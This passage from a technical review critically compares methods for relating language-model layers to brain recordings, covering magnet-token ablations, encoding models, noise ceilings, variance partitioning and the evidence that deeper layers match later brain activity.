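Choosing features by how well a probe can read them can also miss the features a large model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. Disabling features that both the probe and the model's output depended on changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe depended on.

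The selection method therefore seems the more likely reason for the missing effect in Pythia-410M, although both explanations could be partly true. A direct test would select neurons by their effect in both the 70M and 410M models and count how many each model needs.

### Magnet tokens

Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, looked for linguistic layers without a probe. Penn had also co-written the 2022 critique of BERT's pipeline with Niu and Lu. The method uses the length of each hidden state as well as its direction. For one token, such as "the", it works in three steps:

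1. Measure how closely the vector for "the" points in the same direction as each token's vector in the text.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the lengths of the vectors from these similarities.
3. Take the line's $R^2$ as the strength of the magnet and its slope as the polarity.

"The" is a repelling magnet if vectors that point the same way as it tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. Despite the name, this is only a correlation and doesn't show that "the" changes their length.

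Across five models, from BERT to Llama 3.2, tested on 100 English paragraphs, the repelling magnets in early layers were mostly grammatical words such as determiners and conjunctions. Magnet strength correlated with word type, and the correlation reached 0.8 in some early layers but weakened in deeper layers.

Liu and colleagues then trained one copy of BERT to tag parts of speech and another to judge whether a review was positive or negative. They replaced the vectors of strong magnets with zeros, using repelling magnets in layers 1 to 3 and attracting ones in layers 10 to 12, and compared this with zeroing the same number of random tokens. Accuracy is in percent:

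| Layer | Tagging, magnets | Tagging, random | Sentiment, magnets | Sentiment, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 77.9 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 78.5 | 80.8 | 83.8 |
| 3 | 42.7 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 76.3 | 91.0 |
| 12 | 90.2 | 92.9 | 69.6 | 90.4 |

Disrupting magnets in early layers impaired tagging far more than sentiment classification, while disrupting those in late layers impaired sentiment classification more. Liu and colleagues take this as support for early syntax and late meaning in BERT. But the early layers matter for both tasks, since disruption at layer 1 lowered sentiment accuracy to 61.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

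Tagging also requires a label for every "the" and "and", while sentiment can often be judged without them, so erasing grammatical words would hurt tagging more even if no layer specialised in syntax. At layers 10 and 11, tagging accuracy was identical whether the researchers zeroed magnets or random tokens. Perhaps the tagging model had few strong attracting magnets there, in which case the ablation barely tested whether the model relied on them.

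The late sentiment result has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues counted special tokens as possible magnets, and BERT classifiers normally take their answer from one special token, the summary token. If that token was among the magnets, zeroing it near the top layer would ruin the judgement no matter which layer had worked out the meaning. Repeating the ablation without zeroing special tokens, and also on entity and role labelling, would test the proposed layer order much better.

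## How is a model layer compared with brain activity?

To compare a layer with the brain, researchers replace the linguistic labels used in probing with recordings of brain activity from people who heard or read the text given to the model. The most common method is an encoding model, a regression that predicts the recorded activity from the layer's hidden states.

### An encoding model step by step

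Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used a typical version of the method with two families of decoders, OPT and LLaMA:

1. Three people each listened to about 95 podcast stories in a scanner, 20 hours in all. The scanner took an image every two seconds, which gave about 33,000 measurements per voxel.
2. The language model processed transcripts of the same stories, and the researchers kept the hidden state for every word at every layer.
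3. Words come at irregular times, so the researchers interpolated between the word vectors to get one vector for each brain image.
4. They made four copies of these vectors, delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, because blood flow lags behind neural activity. The prediction for the image at 30 seconds therefore draws on the words heard around 22, 24, 26 and 28 seconds.
5. They fitted a separate regression for each voxel and each layer.
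6. They used these regressions to predict activity during stories left out of the fitting, and compared the predictions with the measurements.

Each delayed copy has its own weights, so the regression can fit a faster blood-flow response in one voxel than in another (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*). Researchers can instead smooth the vectors with one standard blood-flow curve for the whole brain. Yang, He and colleagues tried both methods on one layer of multilingual BERT and got similar maps (2026, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*). MEG has no blood-flow lag, so researchers can fit a separate regression for each sensor at each moment after a word appears.

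Step 5 needs an unusual kind of regression because there are so many weights to estimate. A hidden state in the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA has 6,656 numbers, so four delayed copies require 26,624 weights, with only about 33,000 measurements to set them. Ordinary regression would fit much of the noise. Ridge regression limits this by penalising large weights:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \left[\sum_t (y_t - x_t \cdot w)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2\right] = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

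Here $y_t$ is the voxel's activity in image $t$, $x_t$ contains all the delayed hidden states for that image, and $w$ contains the weights. The matrix $X$ and vector $y$ collect $x_t$ and $y_t$ for all the training images, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights shrink towards zero. With one feature, where $X^\top X = 10$ and $X^\top y = 5$, the weight is 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 with $\lambda = 10$. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by testing several values within the training data.

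Ridge regression only partly solves this problem. The 66-billion-parameter OPT needs 36,864 weights, more than there are measurements. Among the OPT models, brain prediction stopped improving beyond about 30 billion parameters, and Antonello and colleagues suspect that the size of the regression is part of the reason. A model with longer vectors can therefore score lower only because there is too little brain data.

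### Brain score and noise ceiling

The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on the held-out data. Researchers usually hold out whole stories or scanning runs because neighbouring images resemble each other. Some use a different measure. In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) tested how often the predictions could identify which of two passages a person had been reading, so guessing would score 50%.

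Raw brain scores are often very small. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, recorded 102 people reading Dutch sentences and reported an average fMRI score of 0.048 for a middle layer of a transformer. Much of the shortfall is noise, because a voxel responds somewhat differently each time a person reads the same sentence, and no model of the text can predict that difference. The noise ceiling estimates the highest score that a perfect model could reach. If the text causes variance $S$ in a voxel's activity, noise adds variance $N$, and researchers average the responses to $n$ presentations, then

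$$\text{noise ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{S + N/n}}$$

Take a voxel with $S = 0.16$ and $N = 0.84$. For a single presentation the ceiling is 0.40, so a model with a brain score of 0.20 has a normalised score of

$$\frac{0.20}{0.40} = 0.50$$

If the researchers averaged ten presentations, the ceiling would rise to 0.81 and the same model's raw score to about 0.40, while the normalised score would stay at 0.50. Raw scores from different experiments are therefore not comparable.

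A normalised score of 0.50 means that the model predicts a quarter of the explainable variance, not half, because variance is compared using the squared values, $0.04/0.16$. Dividing the unsquared 0.20 by the squared 0.16 mixes the two scales and gives 1.25, which is above the supposed maximum of 1. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, warn that researchers often make this mistake by leaving out the square root.

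The ceiling is uncertain. The most direct way to estimate it is to play the same story to the same person several times, and Antonello and colleagues did this by playing one test story ten times. When each person hears a story only once, researchers estimate the ceiling from the agreement between people. Maier and colleagues showed mathematically and in simulations that commonly used estimates of this kind tend to be too low, because each brain combines the shared responses in its own way. If the ceiling estimate is too low, the normalised score will be too high.

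Ceiling estimates can be far off. In Caucheteux and King's MEG results, the middle-layer score was 0.041, about twice the estimated ceiling of 0.020. When a ceiling is probably too low, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the normalised score, capped at 1. That range would be 0.20 to 0.50 for the invented voxel and 0.041 to 1 for the MEG result, which barely narrows the estimate.

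### Why a best layer can mean little

To compare layers with brain regions, researchers often colour each voxel or region by the layer with the highest brain score. Suppose three layers have these scores in one voxel:

| Layer | Brain score | Normalised, with a ceiling of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.198 | 0.495 |
| 9 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 12 | 0.199 | 0.498 |

The map would show this voxel in the colour for layer 9, just as it would if the other two layers had scored zero. Normalising doesn't help, because all three layers have the same ceiling. A correlation measured over ten minutes of scanning, or 300 images, has a standard error of about 0.06 even if every image is independent of the others. The difference between two layers' correlations is less uncertain, because their predictions tend to be wrong in the same places, but a gap of 0.001 is still almost no evidence of which layer is better.

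It is fairer to test the differences between layers directly. Yang and colleagues calculated the difference between two layers for each participant, then checked whether the average difference was larger than the averages they got by randomly reversing the sign of each participant's difference. They did this for every pair of layers in 416 brain regions, and most pairs didn't differ significantly in most regions.

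The best layer can be repeatable but misleading. When Yang and colleagues resampled their participants thousands of times, the best layer usually agreed with the original one in about 90% of regions. But the best-layer maps differed between English, French and Mandarin speakers, who had listened to translations of the same book. Resampling participants tests whether the result depends on who took part, but everyone in a language group heard the same recording. A small preference for layer 9 could come from that translation or narrator and recur in every resample.

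### Variance partitioning

Layers of one model share much of their information, so scoring each layer separately doesn't show what it contributes. Variance partitioning compares how well two sets of features predict brain activity separately and together. It uses $R^2$ on the held-out data rather than correlation, because shares of variance can be added and subtracted.

Suppose static embeddings predict 0.030 of a voxel's variance, layer 9 predicts 0.040, and a joint regression on both predicts 0.045:

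| Part of the variance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only layer 9 predicts it | 0.045 − 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Only static embeddings predict it | 0.045 − 0.040 | 0.005 |
| Either can predict it | 0.030 + 0.040 − 0.045 | 0.025 |

Subtracting the two separate scores would give layer 9 an advantage of only 0.010, which understates what it adds. Hewitt and colleagues developed conditional probing to address the same problem. More than half of the predicted variance is shared, and the regression can't show which feature set is responsible for it. To express a unique part as a share of the explainable variance, researchers divide it by the squared noise ceiling, as in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025). With a ceiling of 0.40, layer 9's unique part is $0.015/0.16$, or about 9%.

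In a vision example from Dupré la Tour and colleagues' tutorial, labels for the objects and actions in silent film clips predicted activity in brain areas that respond to motion and in areas that respond to categories such as faces. The labels probably predicted activity in the motion areas because certain objects and actions tend to move in certain ways. When the researchers added measurements of the motion itself, the joint model attributed the predictions in the motion areas to those measurements, and only the predictions in the category areas to the labels.

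The subtraction works only if the joint regression predicts at least as well as each separate one. It can predict worse, because it has more weights to estimate from the same data. If the joint score in the table were 0.038, static embeddings would have a unique variance of −0.002, but variance can't be negative. Banded ridge regression addresses this problem by giving each feature set its own penalty $\lambda$. Stacking instead fits a separate regression to each feature set and takes a weighted average of their predictions. Lin, Naselaris and colleagues (2024), in *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps*, compared stacking with the usual joint regression on brain responses to photographs. In the best-predicted voxels of one participant, the joint regression was often worse than the best single layer, while stacking never was.

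Lin and colleagues also used joint models to replace the single best layer with a range. They added layers from the bottom up until the model reached 95% of the variance that all the layers together can predict, then repeated this from the top down. The first pass shows how far up the network they needed to go, and the second how far down. If the three layers with scores of 0.198, 0.200 and 0.199 all contained the same information, layer 6 would be enough in the first pass and layer 12 in the second. The correct conclusion would be that the layers can't be distinguished using this voxel, which a best-layer map would hide.

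### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares a layer with the brain without fitting a regression between them. It asks whether the two treat the same pairs of sentences as similar. Take three sentences:

- A: "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director."
- B: "The director brought the equipment to the cameraman."
- C: "The cameraman took the gear to the director."

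A and B have the same words but different roles, while A and C have different words but nearly the same meaning. For each pair, researchers measure how similar the two patterns of voxel activity are, and how similar the two vectors from the model are. These values are invented:

| Pair | Brain | Average of static embeddings | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
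| B and C | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The researchers then correlate the columns, often by rank. Layer 9 puts the pairs in the same order as the brain, so its rank correlation is 1. The static average doesn't distinguish A from B, and its rank correlation is 0. With only three pairs, a perfect match occurs by chance one time in six, so real studies need many more. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) scanned 30 people reading 108 sentences, which form 5,778 pairs. They designed 918 of these pairs to share most of their words, because almost any model can distinguish sentences about different things.

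Similarity analysis can reveal a mismatch that regression would miss. Layer 9 might distinguish A from B in only a few of its thousands of numbers. A regression can give those numbers large weights and the rest weights near zero, so the layer could predict brain activity well even if its representations of A and B were almost identical overall. Similarity analysis doesn't reweight the numbers. It also works for representations that aren't lists of numbers. Fodor and colleagues tested graphs that link each participant in an event to its role, and measured the similarity of two graphs by how many links they shared.

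Using the layer as it is can also be a weakness. Li and Subramani found that a single direction accounts for 90% of the variation in the middle layer of GPT-2 Small. That direction could dominate every similarity, whatever it represents. Irrelevant properties of the sentences, such as length, can also dominate the similarities in the brain data. Fodor and colleagues found that pairs of long sentences produced similar activity in most of the regions they examined, so they had to check that their results held when they removed this effect.

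*Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes how researchers estimate the noise ceiling here as a range. They correlate each person's similarities with the group average twice. Including that person in the average gives too high a value, and leaving them out gives too low a value.

### How this differs from probing

An encoding model tests whether anything in a layer predicts brain activity, whereas a probe tests whether a particular label, such as "agent", can be read from the layer. Caucheteux and King found that hidden states predicted activity even in the early visual cortex, which processes the shapes on the screen. They suggested that the hidden states contain information such as a word's position in the sentence, which correlated with what people saw because there were pauses between sentences.

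Toneva and Wehbe warn against reverse inference, which here means identifying a layer's features from the brain region it predicts. One region can take part in several processes, so a layer that predicts a "meaning area" does not necessarily contain meaning. The warning applies strongly to the language network, where every area responds to both word meaning and syntax.

Two layers can therefore have equal brain scores for different reasons. Suppose layers 3 and 9 each explain 0.040 of a voxel's variance. If they also explain 0.040 together, they account for the same variance. If they explain 0.070 together, each accounts for 0.030 that the other does not, and they share only 0.010. In that case, layer 3's score might reflect how common each word is, while layer 9's reflects who did what to whom.

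Researchers can add labelled features to the joint model to find out which ones are responsible. *Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions Involved in Different Story Reading Subprocesses* (Wehbe et al., 2014) described a chapter of *Harry Potter* with 195 features, including each word's part of speech and its grammatical link to the rest of the sentence. Using MEG recordings of people reading the same chapter, Toneva and Wehbe found that a word's part of speech and its ELMo embedding predicted some of the same activity about 200 milliseconds after the word appeared. That overlap suggests that part of speech, or something correlated with it, helps the embedding predict brain activity. High probe and brain scores for the same layer would not show this, because the two scores could come from different information.

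## Do deeper layers match later or higher-level brain activity?

Researchers have reported that middle layers predict brain activity best overall, while deeper layers predict it best in regions far from perception and at longer delays after a word. Only the findings about regions and delays support the claim that deeper layers match higher-level or later brain activity, because a middle layer could predict best overall even if depth were unrelated to region or delay.

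### The middle-layer advantage

Toneva and Wehbe compared layers using fMRI recordings from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time. They varied how many of the most recent words each model received. With more than 15 words, the middle layers of ELMo, BERT-base and Transformer-XL (a transformer built to handle long texts) predicted brain activity best. The deepest layers' predictions improved steeply as the context grew to about ten words, then got worse.

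They also altered BERT one layer at a time, replacing the learned attention with an even average over all tokens. This improved brain prediction in layers 1 to 6 for contexts of up to 25 words, but made it worse in most deeper layers. The altered models also beat the original on 8 of 13 grammatical tests, though those wins came from changes to three different layers. An early layer's low brain score may therefore reflect how it happens to weigh the context rather than an early stage of processing.

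Caucheteux and King found the same pattern in 36 transformers with 4 to 12 layers, all trained on the same Wikipedia text. Some learned to predict the next word and others to fill in masked words, and in both groups brain scores rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Scores for layers between half and three quarters of the way up were higher than for the input layers by 0.031 in fMRI and 0.009 in MEG, but higher than for the output layers by only 0.011 and 0.003. The middle layers' advantage is therefore mostly over layers that have used little or no context.

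Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 whole models in 2021 and found that larger ones predicted brain activity better, according to the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023). Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, which the researchers took as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language.

Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, objected that none of those datasets had more than nine participants, and that the models differed in size, vocabulary and training text. They trained their own recurrent networks, GPT-2s and BERTs on shared text collections, and compared them with fMRI recordings of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*. The recurrent networks were worse than GPT-2 at predicting text but had higher brain scores on average.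 Increasing the number of layers from one to four raised the average correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity by 0.02 for GPT-2, 0.01 for BERT and 0.004 for the recurrent network. Pasquiou and colleagues combined all of a model's layers in one regression, so these results can't show which layer was best.

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 and found a general trend for intermediate layers to match brain activity best. The best layer varies between models, however. In the podcast study by Antonello and colleagues, LLaMA models peaked relatively early and then declined slowly, while OPT models peaked about three quarters of the way up. In the encoder of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, scores rose all the way to the top layer. The reviewers judged each study's support by eye and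 did not pool effect sizes, and they warn that the studies are too varied to show more than a qualitative pattern.

The layer that best matches brain activity also varies with the quality of the model. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, a study of epilepsy patients with electrodes on the brain, the best match came at relatively earlier layers in larger models. There is good evidence for a middle-layer advantage in the sense that the best layer is usually neither the first nor the last, but this doesn't identify a particular depth.

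### Composition, then prediction

In 2024, Richard Antonello and Emily Cheng proposed an explanation, summarised by López-Cardona and colleagues, in which a decoder processes text in two phases. In the first, which they call composition, the earlier layers combine words into increasingly abstract descriptions of the text. In the second, prediction, the later layers use those descriptions to predict the next word. If brain activity mostly resembles the descriptions built during composition, brain scores should rise until the model switches to prediction and then fall.

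Their evidence involves intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent ways in which a layer's vectors vary. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to specify any point on it, so its intrinsic dimensionality is 2. Yang and colleagues estimated this number for multilingual BERT from the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$. For $N$ vectors, the basic form of the estimate is

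$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\left(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\right)}$$

The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first in one dimension but only 1.07 times as far in ten, so in ten dimensions the logarithms of these ratios are small and the estimated dimension is large.

Antonello and Cheng found that layers with higher intrinsic dimensionality predicted brain activity better, and that these layers were mostly in the middle. As training continued, the composition phase shrank into fewer layers. This would explain why LLaMA, which was trained on more text, peaks earlier in its layers than OPT.

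Yang and colleagues found that dimensionality in multilingual BERT did not follow the brain scores. It peaked at layer 10 of 12, whereas the brain scores were highest in the middle layers. This limits the scope of the explanation but doesn't refute it, because Antonello and Cheng studied decoders, and BERT has no phase in which it prepares the next word.

*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* reports that the layers that contribute most to a model's next-word prediction also tend to match the brain better. This probably doesn't conflict with the account, because a layer that identifies what a sentence is about can contribute a lot to a prediction, even if later layers convert the result into a word.

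### Distance from auditory cortex

The most detailed evidence that deeper layers match higher-level regions is in *Contextual Feature Extraction Hierarchies Converge in Large Language Models and the Brain* (Mischler, Li and colleagues, 2024). Eight patients with implanted electrodes listened to 20 to 30 minutes of speech, and 707 of the electrodes responded to it. The researchers used 12 language models, each with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters, to predict the activity around the middle of each word.

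The researchers measured how far each electrode was from the primary auditory cortex, where the cortex first processes sound. The best-predicting layer was generally deeper for electrodes farther away. To score each model, they grouped the electrodes by distance into 10-millimetre bands, found the centre of mass of the brain scores across layers in each band, and correlated it with distance.

Models that did better on tests of reading comprehension and common sense scored higher on this measure (r = 0.79). The correlation was stronger (r = 0.89) when the researchers ordered the electrodes by how quickly each responded. These correlations compare models with one another and don't measure how closely any one model's layers match the order of regions.

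The method can also make a small preference look large. Mischler and colleagues rescaled each electrode's scores to run from 0 to 1 across layers. Take an invented electrode that three layers predict almost equally well:

| Layer | Brain score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.201 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.202 | 1 |

The centre of mass is layer 20.0 for the original scores and layer 26.7 for the rescaled scores. Averaging over many electrodes reduces random noise, so an orderly gradient is still evidence of a real preference, though the preference may be tiny.

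Much of the effect seems to depend on context. The researchers repeated the analysis with the models limited to the last 1 to 100 tokens. The link between a model's test performance and its match to the order of regions was statistically significant only with 50 tokens or more. Context also improved predictions more in the inferior frontal gyrus, a high-level language area, than in auditory areas. A simple explanation is that regions further from auditory cortex respond to longer stretches of text, and deeper layers have combined information from more of that text. This would produce a gradient even without a sequence of grammatical and semantic stages.

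The gradient also starts in auditory cortex, which is outside the language network. Areas that process sound should differ from areas that process language, whether or not regions within the network differ from each other. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* likewise reports that the best layer varies between regions in an organised hierarchy. In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found a similar progression in fMRI, from auditory to temporal and frontal areas.

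### No regional order in *The Little Prince*

Other fMRI studies have found no such gradient. In his doctoral thesis, *Deciphering the Neural Bases of Language Comprehension Using Latent Linguistic Representations*, Pasquiou (2023) fitted a separate regression to each layer of 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2. In both models, brain scores rose until about layer 9 or 10 and then mostly levelled off, similarly in all the regions he examined. BERT models with 2 to 10 layers showed a similar pattern. He also tested individual attention heads and found none that specialised in particular regions.

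Pasquiou concluded that text models transform their input continuously instead of in stages. He contrasted them with models that process recorded speech, in which early layers fit auditory areas best and later layers fit higher-level areas best. A text model receives its input as words, so it has nothing that corresponds to the brain's processing of sounds.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea in three languages, with 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who heard *The Little Prince* in their own language. In the pairwise tests described earlier, most layers of multilingual BERT didn't differ significantly in how well they matched activity in most of the 416 brain regions. Whether a region had a stable best layer in one language was also unrelated to whether it had one in another, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.022.

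The brain scores hardly changed across layers, even though the layers' vectors became less similar the further apart the layers were. The default mode network, which helps people follow stories, had the highest average score, 0.038, compared with 0.019 in visual areas. But the ranking of these large networks was nearly the same at all 12 layers and in all three languages, so going deeper into the model did not shift its match towards higher-level areas.

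They also compared BERT's last layer with fastText's static embeddings, and fastText had the higher average score in all three languages. BERT should have scored clearly higher if using context mattered as much as the idea of a shared hierarchy suggests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BERT, because its vectors hold 768 numbers and fastText's only 300, so the regression had more weights to estimate from the same recordings. The two models were also trained on different text.

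A comparison within multilingual BERT avoids most of these problems. In 46 of the 416 regions (about 11%) in the English data, layer 12 predicted activity that layer 0 could not. Layer 0 made no unique contribution in any region. Context therefore helps predict brain activity, but the 46 regions were not concentrated in the areas that researchers associate with processing context.

Pasquiou's listeners and the English speakers in the study by Yang and colleagues are probably largely the same people, because both groups' recordings come from the same public collection. These null results therefore overlap, and the Mandarin and French recordings add more evidence.

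### Later activity within a region

The evidence on timing is stronger. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They reduced each vector from GPT2-XL's 48 layers to 50 numbers, then fitted regressions to predict the recorded activity at delays from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after, in steps of 25 milliseconds. They then correlated each layer's number with the delay at which its predictions were best.

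They ran the analysis on 1,709 words that were GPT2-XL's top guess, and again on 1,808 words that were not among its top five guesses:

| Region | Electrodes | Correlation, predicted words | Correlation, unpredicted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus (near auditory cortex) | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
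| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

For predicted words, deeper layers matched later brain activity in three of the four regions. The exception was the region near auditory cortex, where neurons probably respond more to speech sounds than to whole words. Goldstein and colleagues found the same overall pattern with Llama 2.

Within each region, deeper layers matched later activity. In the inferior frontal gyrus, all 48 layers predicted activity, and predictions from deeper layers tended to peak later. Layer 22 predicted activity best overall. Two subdivisions of the gyrus peaked at nearly the same time on average, at 155 and 152 milliseconds. This fits the earlier evidence that areas of the language network respond alike. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the brain may reuse the same local circuits over time to do what a transformer does in successive layers.

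The p-values for these correlations, some below one in a trillion, assume that the 48 layers are independent observations. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so their peaks tend to shift together, and the real uncertainty is much larger. A further analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes and between patients still found a clear effect of layer on timing, and is better evidence for the result.

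In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) tested whether deeper layers match later brain activity, using 22 models and MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They ran the regression in reverse, predicting each layer's vectors from the brain activity, and correlated the depth of nine layers with the time at which each was easiest to predict.

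| Model | Context | Correlation between depth and time |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 50 words | 0.99 |
| GPT2-XL | 50 words | 0.85 |
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 50 words | 0.44 (not significant) |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 50 words | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | none | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 1,000 words | 0.93 |

The order also appeared in Mamba and RecurrentGemma, which aren't standard transformers, but not in untrained models. It was much weaker in BERT and RoBERTa.

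The correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from nine points, each averaged over nine models, and averaging removes most of the scatter. It also measures how regular the order is, not how long the delays are, so nine peaks spaced exactly 10 milliseconds apart would give a correlation of 1.

### Could a shift from one word to the next explain the delays?

These results might have a simpler explanation. Goldstein and colleagues took the vector for each word from the position of the previous word, before either the model or the listener had received the word itself. This vector mainly represents the previous word in the early layers, and represents the model's prediction of the current word in the late layers. The brain responds to the previous word first, so a gradual shift between the two could make deeper layers match progressively later brain activity even if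 the brain processed each word in a single step.

The podcast has about 5,000 words in 30 minutes, or one every 360 milliseconds. Suppose that the brain's response to any word peaks 200 milliseconds after the word begins. Measured from the start of the current word, the response to the previous word then peaks at −160 milliseconds:

| Layer | What its vector represents | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
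| Early | the previous word | −160 ms |
| Middle | an equal mixture of both | about 20 ms |
| Late | the current word | 200 ms |

The middle value depends on the two responses being broad enough to overlap. Deeper layers would match later activity almost perfectly, even though the brain would have no stages that correspond to the layers.

Goldstein and colleagues tested for this problem by creating 10,000 sets of artificial middle layers, each blending GPT2-XL's first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers gave significantly higher correlations between depth and delay than the artificial ones (p < 0.01). This rules out a linear blend as the full explanation, but the layers could still shift from the previous word to the next in a nonlinear way. For instance, a model might lose most of the information about the previous word in its early layers and predict the next word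 only near the top.

Two other details in their results count against the simple explanation. In the temporal pole, layer 1 peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after it. This gap of roughly 500 milliseconds is longer than the average time between words, so a shift between two neighbouring words would not fully account for it. Also, if the late layers match the brain because they represent the current word, the order of the layers' peaks should weaken when the model's guess is wrong. It did weaken in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and the temporal pole, but it barely changed in the inferior frontal gyrus, which therefore gives the best evidence for something more than a shift between words.

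The explanation also fits much of what Raugel and colleagues found. In a decoder, a word's vector gradually turns into a prediction of the next word, and the brain responds to that next word later. The order should therefore be clearest in models that predict the next word well, as they found. It should be weak in very small models, in models without context, and in BERT, whose last layer returns to representing the word in the same position, and they found this too. But these results also fit the idea that better models process language more as the brain does, so they don't show which explanation is right.

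Raugel and colleagues checked whether predictability explained the order in which the layers peak. They compared the most and least expected words for Llama 3 and found correlations of 0.92 and 0.83, with no significant difference in the timing of the layers. But they sorted words by how predictable the current word was, while a shift towards the next word depends on how predictable the next word is. A more direct test would add static embeddings of the previous, current and next words to the regression and check whether the layers' remaining contributions peak in the same order.

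### Why the studies disagree

The recording method explains part of the disagreement, because fMRI is too slow to capture brief differences between layers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also acknowledge that averaging the signal over whole regions could hide preferences in smaller patches. But the slowness of fMRI can't explain why studies that use it disagree with one another about regions.

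Differences in context length may matter more. Yang and colleagues gave their models only the current sentence, which averaged 15 words. Mischler and colleagues found a significant effect only with 50 tokens or more, and the order in time that Raugel and colleagues found kept strengthening as context increased to about 50 words. Deep layers differ from shallow ones largely in how much context they have mixed in, so a short context may remove the differences a study is meant to detect. Repeating the *Little Prince* analysis with a few hundred words of context would be an easy test.

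Model size is a less convincing explanation. Most of the null results come from BERT and the smallest GPT-2, while Mischler and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters. But Yang and colleagues also tried a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral, the model family that performed best in Mischler and colleagues' tests. Its layers differed more than BERT's, but only in limited areas, and they still showed no progression from lower-level to higher-level regions.

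The two studies also tested different things. Yang and colleagues tested whether two layers differ reliably in a given region, while Mischler and colleagues tested whether slight layer preferences form a consistent pattern across many electrodes. Both results could be correct if the preferences are real but small, as in the invented electrode whose scores ranged from 0.200 to 0.202. In that case, knowing a layer's depth would help very little in predicting which region it matches. On balance, deeper layers seem to match later activity in some language areas, though the shift between words may account for part of the effect. The evidence that deeper layers match higher-level regions is weaker, and the best of it depends on including auditory cortex.

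### Parts of speech, names and roles

None of these studies tests whether the layers where parts of speech, entities and roles become readable match the brain in the same order. Deeper layers aren't necessarily more semantic, either. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* reports that early layers match the brain mainly through the words themselves, and late layers through information about position.

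Goldstein and colleagues came closest to testing the features directly. They built four sets of vectors for sounds, word parts, syntax and meaning without using GPT2-XL, and ran the same analysis of delays on them. The syntax vectors used 212 numbers to encode the part of speech of each word, of the word it depends on, and of its leftmost and rightmost dependents in the sentence's grammatical tree. For meaning, they used 96 numbers from inside a program trained to recognise named entities.

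These vectors predicted brain activity less well than GPT2-XL's did, and their peaks did not follow the expected order from sound to meaning (p > 0.1). This is only weak evidence against the classical order, because with four levels a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to reach the usual significance threshold, and even a fairly orderly sequence could fall short. The vectors also don't isolate the features. The syntax vectors mix a word's class with those of its neighbours in the tree, and the vectors from the entity program may contain much more than entity types. None of the four sets included semantic-role labels.

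## Which linguistic features account for the match with the brain?

An encoding model shows how well a language model's layer predicts brain activity, but not which information in the layer is responsible. Researchers test this by removing information from the language model's hidden states, input sentences or training text, and measuring how much the brain score falls.

### Removing one property at a time

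In *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2023) removed linguistic properties from the hidden states of BERT-base. They used fMRI recordings of 18 people listening to a story about 55 minutes long. They tested six of the ten properties that Jawahar and colleagues had probed: sentence length, tree depth, top constituents (the sequence of a sentence's largest phrases), tense, subject number and object number (whether each is singular or plural).

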